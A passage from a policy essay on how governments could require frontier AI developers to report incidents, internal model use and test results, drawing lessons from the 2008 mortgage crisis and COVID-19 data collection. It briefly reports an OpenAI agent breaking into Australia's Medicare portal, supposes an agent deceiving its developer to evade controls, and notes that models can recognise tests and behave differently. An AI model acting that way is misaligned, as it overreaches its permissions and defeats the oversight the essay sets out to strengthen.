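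The government learned of the break-in at its own portal at least 63 days after it happened, the shortest possible gap between the agent getting in in June and the news arriving in September. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, and New York will give them three. A fair judgement of OpenAI therefore depends on when it realised what its agent had done.

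A faster deadline might not have helped Australia, because none of the AI laws described above clearly required OpenAI to notify it. A break-in with minor effects would count under California's law only in unusual circumstances, for example if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The break-in might have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the European Code, but OpenAI would have reported it to the European AI Office. New York's law had not yet taken effect, and the American task force did not issue its instruction until October.

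These laws send reports to the authority that regulates the developer, which may be in a different country from the victim. Nearly all governments have no frontier developer of their own, so they would need either a reporting law that applies to foreign companies or an agreement with a government that receives the reports. Otherwise they depend on the company to inform them voluntarily.

### Three proposals

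The most detailed proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July with Democrat Lori Trahan as a co-sponsor. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive developers' reports. Like SB 53, it would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it would add duties as companies grow.

| Developer | Size over the past three years | Main duties |
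|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Report incidents within 72 hours, publish a report on each new model |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, and send a summary of risks from internal use every three months |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Also submit to continuous assessment by a licensed outside body |

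The bill defines incidents more broadly than California does. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count, even if no one was hurt, and so would any loss of control of a model. The Medicare breach would therefore probably have qualified, although OpenAI would have reported it to an American official. Each report would have to state whether the incident involved internal use.

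The fine is again up to $1 million per violation, but each day would count as a separate violation, so a developer that reported an incident 90 days late could owe up to $90 million. That is much closer to the European penalties than to California's.

For the very large developers, the outside assessors are the most important part of the bill. They could see unredacted records and question staff, and would have to assess internal use as well as released models. At least every six months, they would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. They would also have to describe any important limits on what the company let them see. The developer would choose its own assessor, which creates a temptation to pick a lenient one. The bill tries to counter this with conflict-of-interest rules and by letting the Under Secretary revoke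 an assessor's licence if the models it approves turn out to be too risky.

These measures would take time to come into effect. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to set up incident reporting, and large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. The requirement for outside assessment would begin a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first assessor with the capacity to take on a client.

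In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group in Washington, made a narrower proposal that would require developers to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This would fill a gap in what governments know. If AI does a growing share of the research, each model may arrive sooner than the last, and a government that plans around the current pace will be unprepared. Ziosi's study lists fully automated AI research among the problems California still has to prepare for. But the share is hard to define. A company could get very different answers by counting lines of code, hours saved or experiments run, so the disclosures would be of little use without a common measure.

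Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went furthest in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

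The waiting period would matter for information as well as speed. At present, a government may not learn about a model until the company is already using it to develop a successor. Evaluators working inside the company during a 60-day wait would have twice as long as the August framework allows and would not have to rely on a quarterly summary. The plan would also make the government responsible for what it learned, because officials with the power to block training could no longer say the decision was the company's.

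### Secrecy, cost and regulatory capture

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. Detailed test results can reveal to competitors how a company trained a model. The FRONTIER Act would let companies remove trade secrets from what they publish, provided they justify each removal and send the Under Secretary the full text. This is a reasonable compromise, but the drafting needs work because another part of the bill entitles the Under Secretary only to a redacted copy of the yearly audit. The redactions could hide the details an official needs.

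Security is a more difficult problem because a government office that collected reports on every frontier model's weaknesses would be an excellent target for spies. The bill would limit access to officials with a specific need to know. Under the August framework, the government would reportedly keep models in high-security environments and log who used them. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest that companies give regulators information about insider threats in confidence and leave it out of public summaries.

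The rules can be public even if a model's weaknesses are kept secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in August that a safety rulebook "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it. That seems right. Publishing the thresholds for review, or the names of the officials who carry it out, would help an attacker very little. Trahan argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where people can question it, rather than in the national security apparatus. However, a civilian agency might struggle to get the classified expertise needed to judge a model's use in cyberattacks or weapons.

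The cost to small firms is a weaker objection to these rules. A company that has spent less than $1 billion on AI development in three years would be exempt from most of the FRONTIER Act, and California fines only developers with revenue above $500 million. A small company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would still have to report incidents, but very few small companies can afford to train such a model.

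In August, smaller laboratories complained that they had no part in the discussions. Companies that release open weights did not know whether they could submit a model for review or what would happen if they did. The smaller laboratories worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" models from the largest companies, so being left out of a voluntary scheme could hurt a small firm more than taking part would.

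This leads to the charge of regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had used the term for Amodei's plan. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, had earlier called the August framework a "de facto licensing regime".

There is evidence that the industry has influenced the rules. CSIS found that the state bills that became law mostly mirrored what companies were already doing, while the strictest bills failed. Anthropic had published its own model framework to inform the debate. Experts also move between research, government and industry. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53 that Ziosi co-wrote, one is now at the California office that receives the reports, one is at Anthropic and one is at OpenAI. These moves don't imply wrongdoing, and the state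 probably could not find enough qualified people any other way.

Regulatory capture is a more serious danger for some of these measures than for others. A government power to block training could protect companies that have already trained their models, and so could an official certification that only a few firms know how to get. A requirement to report security breaches within 72 hours seems much less likely to help a large developer shut out its rivals.

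## Drafting a reporting rule for AI developers from the two crises

An incident report covers a single event. To track what frontier models can do between incidents, a government would need something closer to the OCC's 2008 order, under which nine banks reported on their mortgages every month. No government has issued such an order to AI developers. Drafting one for a handful of them is useful because nearly every clause involves a choice that some agency got right or wrong in 2008 or 2020. The clauses suggested below are inferences from the two crises, except where a named author or group has proposed the same thing.

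The OCC needed only a letter because it already supervised the banks. Nobody supervises American AI developers in that way, so Congress would have to pass a law first. An executive order would be faster, but a new president could revoke it. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* warned of this while President Biden's Executive Order 14110 still required developers to report to the government. President Trump later revoked that order.

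### Earlier comparisons with banks and epidemics

Most writers who look to another industry for a model of AI oversight choose banking. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues for supervision, in which officials can read a company's internal documents, question its staff and decide when to step in. This suits a field where governments don't yet know which rules to write, and officials could learn of new capabilities before the public does. Wills also warns that supervisors may go easy on companies that could hire them at much higher salaries, that they may use their discretion arbitrarily, and that hackers may target the secrets supervisors hold.

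*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues well against relying on a reporting order alone. Companies learn to satisfy a predictable form while ignoring its purpose, so officials must be free to ask for whatever they need. The essay considers such supervision affordable because only three to six American companies work at the frontier. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The same staffing for six developers would take 90 to 120 people. The OCC did not rely on its order alone either, since its examiners already worked with the same nine banks.

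*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) starts from Basel III, the international bank rules written after 2008 to deal with risks that build up across many banks at once. Governments that judge one AI model at a time could miss the same kind of danger. If a trick that defeats one company's safeguards also works on its rivals' models, an office with reports from all of them can see a pattern that no single company can. This is a strong reason to have every developer report on the same form.

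Comparisons with public health mostly concern how to count incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Raaj and McGregor, 2026) points out that analysts cannot measure risk from a list of incidents unless they also know how widely people use the systems and how many incidents go unreported. It contrasts most AI with self-driving cars, whose makers must report incidents, so analysts can calculate a rate per distance travelled.

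### Who must report

The OCC supervised about 1,700 national banks but needed data from only nine, which did over 90 percent of national banks' mortgage servicing, according to Dugan. A reporting rule for AI could likewise cover only the largest developers. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would cover companies that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

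The order should name developers and leave them to list their models, because a system's abilities depend on the surrounding software and the available computing power as well as on the model, as ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) points out. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill introduced in June, relies on officials to designate the models it covers, but they can hardly designate a model that the company has not disclosed.

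The OCC's order left out the worst risks because it did not cover independent mortgage companies. An AI order should therefore apply to any company that trains a large enough model, whatever its main business. ARI would have the regulator review the computing threshold regularly, because better methods may let smaller training runs produce models as capable as today's best. The order would still not reach foreign developers who release their weights, so the government would have to test their models itself.

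### What they would report

The OCC collected one row per loan. An AI order could collect one row per model, including models that only the company's staff use.

| Fields | Examples | Experience behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A permanent number for each model and for the model it came from | Refinanced mortgages got new numbers with no link to the old ones |
| Internal use | Start date, number of users and agents, access to the internet and company code | Lenders reported new loans but not what happened to them afterwards |
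| Tests | Every test, including those that found nothing, and the conditions | Laboratories in California left out negative results |
| Incidents | Each incident, plus total hours of agent use | Counts of positive tests meant little without the number of tests |
| Research by AI | Share of computing power spent on autonomous work, share of the output that people check | Servicers counted "help" in different ways until the OCC set a definition |

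ARI proposes both measures in the last row, and prefers them to companies' own estimates of how many researchers the AI replaces.

Hours of use matter because a raw count of incidents mixes up several things. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), which also borrows from epidemiology, separates three of them. In the form of an equation,

reported incidents = hours of use × incidents per hour × share noticed and reported

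Suppose a developer reports 4 incidents in one quarter and 12 in the next, while its agents' working time rises from 1 million hours to 6 million. The reported rate has halved, from 4 to 2 per million hours. But if the developer noticed 50% of incidents in the first quarter and 25% in the second, the true rate was 8 per million hours both times (4 ÷ 0.5, and 12 ÷ 0.25 ÷ 6). The agency therefore also needs to know how the developer looks for incidents, and should plant test incidents to check its monitoring.

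For test results, the order should record how much access the testers had. Mehta suggests counting an hour of testing in full if the tester can examine the model's weights, and as 0.2 hours if the tester has only the public interface. On that scale, 300 hours with full access count for more than 1,000 hours through the public interface (300 against 200). Mehta says the two values are placeholders, but a report of "1,000 hours of testing" would mean very little without stating the testers' access.

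Reporting a few dozen fields per model would be a light burden compared with answering HHS's daily questions to hospitals, since a developer has only a few models to describe. Testing the models would be most of the work.

### Whose definitions

The OCC let the banks comment on its draft definitions but kept the final say. AI developers should also be able to comment on draft definitions, because they know the tests best, but the regulator should make the final decision so that developers don't write their own terms.

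Leaving the definitions for later is a mistake. HHS launched its hospital platform without a data dictionary, and hospitals were unsure which beds to count. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, but four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The OCC had an easier task because its nine firms were in one industry and already used words like "delinquent". An AI agency would have about as few firms but much less agreement on terms.

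Definitions should also counter the reporting company's incentive to overcount or undercount. The OCC counted relief only when the servicer and borrower had reached an agreement, because servicers were under pressure to show large totals. AI developers would rather report few incidents, so the definition of an incident should be broad and include attempts that the company's controls stopped.

Companies' measures can also disagree with outsiders' on important questions. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found in its benchmarking that its Mythos models were on a faster trend than earlier ones, while the independent group Epoch AI saw no recent speed-up as of August. Both could be right about what they measured, but a government that wants to know whether AI is speeding up AI development needs the same measure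 from every company.

### How often, and how soon

The OCC took about four months to go from its first meeting with the banks to a published report. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari and colleagues. Suppose a regulator had called its first meeting on the day a model like that went into use, and then moved exactly as fast as the OCC:

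| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Staff start using the model, and the regulator meets the developers |
| 22 | The regulator sends its order |
| 42 | The developer announces the model |
| 53 | Developers' first data are due |
| 125 | The regulator publishes its first report |

Even at the OCC's unusually quick pace, the first data would arrive 11 days after the announcement, so the order has to be in place before the model exists.

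A standing order on the OCC's schedule would still be too slow. The banks reported within 30 days of the end of each month. If a developer filed at that deadline, a model that went into use on a random day would appear in a report 30 to 60 days later, with only a 40 percent chance (12 ÷ 30) of appearing within six weeks. The chance is slightly better with California's quarterly summaries, but only if the company files on the day the quarter ends.

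The solution is to combine regular reports with reports of specific events. ARI adapts this from the rules for publicly listed companies, which file accounts every quarter and announce important changes within four business days. ARI would apply the four-day deadline to a significant change in how far a company has automated its research, and the order should also apply it to the start of internal use. Four business days are normally no more than six calendar days, so officials would have at least 36 days before a Mythos-style announcement. That is enough time for some tests, but not for a long dispute about definitions.

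Congress is moving slowly in this direction. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three bills under consideration in early December: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. They consider SAFE the strongest, partly because it would place government evaluators inside the companies. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, long enough for 13 consecutive six-week periods of internal use.

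Congress could shorten the wait by starting with the simplest fields. The OCC accepted incomplete data at first and promised in its letter to contact each bank about the gaps. A developer could likewise report almost at once when internal use began and what internet access the model has, then supply standard test results later.

The agency also needs a quick way to add a question. The Paperwork Reduction Act held up the CDC's questions about remdesivir in 2020. An order addressed to six named companies would probably fall below the Act's threshold, but a general rule would not, so the statute should include an exemption from the Act.

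### Who checks the reports

The OCC's vendor could check the banks' records against financial reports the banks already had to file. AI developers file no comparable reports about their models, so checking their test results means repeating some of the tests.

The White House is relying on auditors whom the AI companies choose. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, with no deadline for completing the audits. This arrangement carries a risk seen in the mortgage boom, when Clayton Holdings reported only to the banks that hired it, and they bought many of the loans it had faulted. AI auditors should also have to send their findings to the government, as the original FRONTIER Act would require.

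ARI goes further and would have government staff do all the examinations at first, because no healthy market of independent testers exists yet. Private testers could join later, and the companies' fees would pass through a fund the regulator controls. This order seems better, since an agency that has never run the tests would struggle to judge tests run by others.

The reporting rule would cost much more than the government now spends. Fist and colleagues recommend giving CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its present budget. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a related point about a proposal to require CAISI testing before release. Because developers could go ahead with a release if CAISI missed its deadline, the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff to finish on time.

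The agency need not repeat everything. Suppose a company reports on ten models and two of the reports are false. If officials retest three models chosen at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the two is

1 − (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8) ≈ 53 percent

A company would take a considerable risk with each false report. HUD's own partial count gave it a similar check on its vendor in 2012.

### Who else sees them, and what the public gets

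An AI reporting order should name state offices as recipients from the start, to avoid a repeat of federal regulators' refusal to work with the states on mortgage data. New York's office will be part of its financial regulator, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The American agency should also have to pass an incident report, within a few days, to the government of any country where a victim is located. A list of only American recipients would not have helped Australia after the Medicare breach. This would be the most valuable clause for the many countries with no frontier developer, and it would require very little work from American officials.

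Companies will ask how the government may use what they disclose. ARI proposes a better compromise than the National Mortgage Database's ban on enforcement. A developer would face no penalty merely for a truthful disclosure or for correcting an honest mistake, but would be penalised for a statement it knew to be false. Mehta worries that the government could use safety reports to spy on companies or punish those out of political favour, and wants the law to limit the permitted uses. South Korea's publication of patients' routes shows why the law should set these limits before the government collects the data.

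From January 2027, California will publish an annual report of anonymised, combined incident data, according to Crowell & Moring's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*. This format works well for thousands of hospitals but poorly for a handful of developers, because readers will often guess which company a serious incident involved. It would be more honest to publish some figures by company every quarter, such as the number of incidents, hours of agent use, completed tests and late reports.

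Details of how to defeat a model's safeguards should stay secret. New York lets developers remove these details and trade secrets from what they publish, but requires them to keep the full version for five years. An official can later check whether a company hid a danger or only something embarrassing.

### If a company refuses or the law expires

No AI developer depends on the government the way hospitals depend on Medicare payments, so the closest equivalent to threatening those payments is threatening to withhold permission to operate. Wills suggests a law that would forbid companies from doing training runs above a certain size unless they accept supervision.

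An agency that could stop a training run over a late report would have too much power. Daily fines, as in the original FRONTIER Act, are a more proportionate penalty for late or missing reports. ARI would allow an emergency halt for severe and immediate dangers, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. A refusal to report should not count as such a danger by itself, though it might be evidence of one.

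ARI would also let the scheme expire after nine years unless Congress renews it. An expiry date guards against useless paperwork and a hostile government inheriting the system. But it can leave a gap, as it did for six months in 2024 when hospitals' duty to report lapsed. Congress should review the AI scheme at least a year before it ends. The agency should own its copy of the data and keep it after the scheme ends, so that no contractor can take the records away, as ADP did when it cut off the Federal Reserve.

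### Where the comparison is weak

A mortgage servicer knows who has paid because it collects the money, but a developer does not know whether its model can help design a weapon until somebody tests it. COVID-19 testing is a closer parallel, since there was no result to report until a laboratory had done the work. If the order covered only existing results, a company could reduce its reporting by testing less, so the order has to require a minimum set of tests. Other reported items, such as computing power, dates and access permissions, come from ordinary business records and are much more like loan data.

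Developers and researchers also replace tests of AI capability within months as models master them, whereas a missed mortgage payment meant the same thing in 2008 as in 2018. Mehta would revise the form at least once a year, with a faster procedure for new dangers. Unless companies ran the old and new tests on the same models for a while, this would break the trend, and a new test would, like Google's mobility index, have no earlier results for comparison. Models can also recognise some tests and behave differently in them, so a good result is weaker evidence than a record of payments.

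Like mortgage servicers, and unlike most phone companies, AI developers have a stake in the answers they give. They may want to look powerful to investors and harmless to regulators, which makes their errors harder to predict than the servicers'. Banks have manipulated even the standard measures of risk by choosing favourable assumptions. A bank's risk-weighted assets determine how much capital it needs. Under the current Basel rules, a bank that estimates these assets with its own model must use at least 72.5 percent of the figure from a standard method. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $50 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. Mehta would similarly make AI developers publish a standard score beside their own.

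Stolen test reports could show an attacker how to get dangerous help from a model, whereas stolen loan records would expose borrowers' finances. The LessWrong essay suggests that officials examine a model's inner workings at the company's offices and never take a copy away. That would remove the worst risk, but the reports would still need strong protection.

Mehta raises the most serious objection to his own proposal. Banking has audited accounts, investors who continually judge each bank, and central banks that can lend in a panic. AI has none of these, so ratios and forms borrowed from banking could create false confidence. He would therefore treat the measures as provisional and test them in exercises. The Federal Reserve's reassuring figures on homeowners' equity in 2005 show that false confidence is a real danger. The OCC handled gaps in its data better by publishing the share of loans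 that had no credit score. If a company has not tested for a dangerous capability, an AI agency should likewise report the result as unknown instead of counting it as safe.
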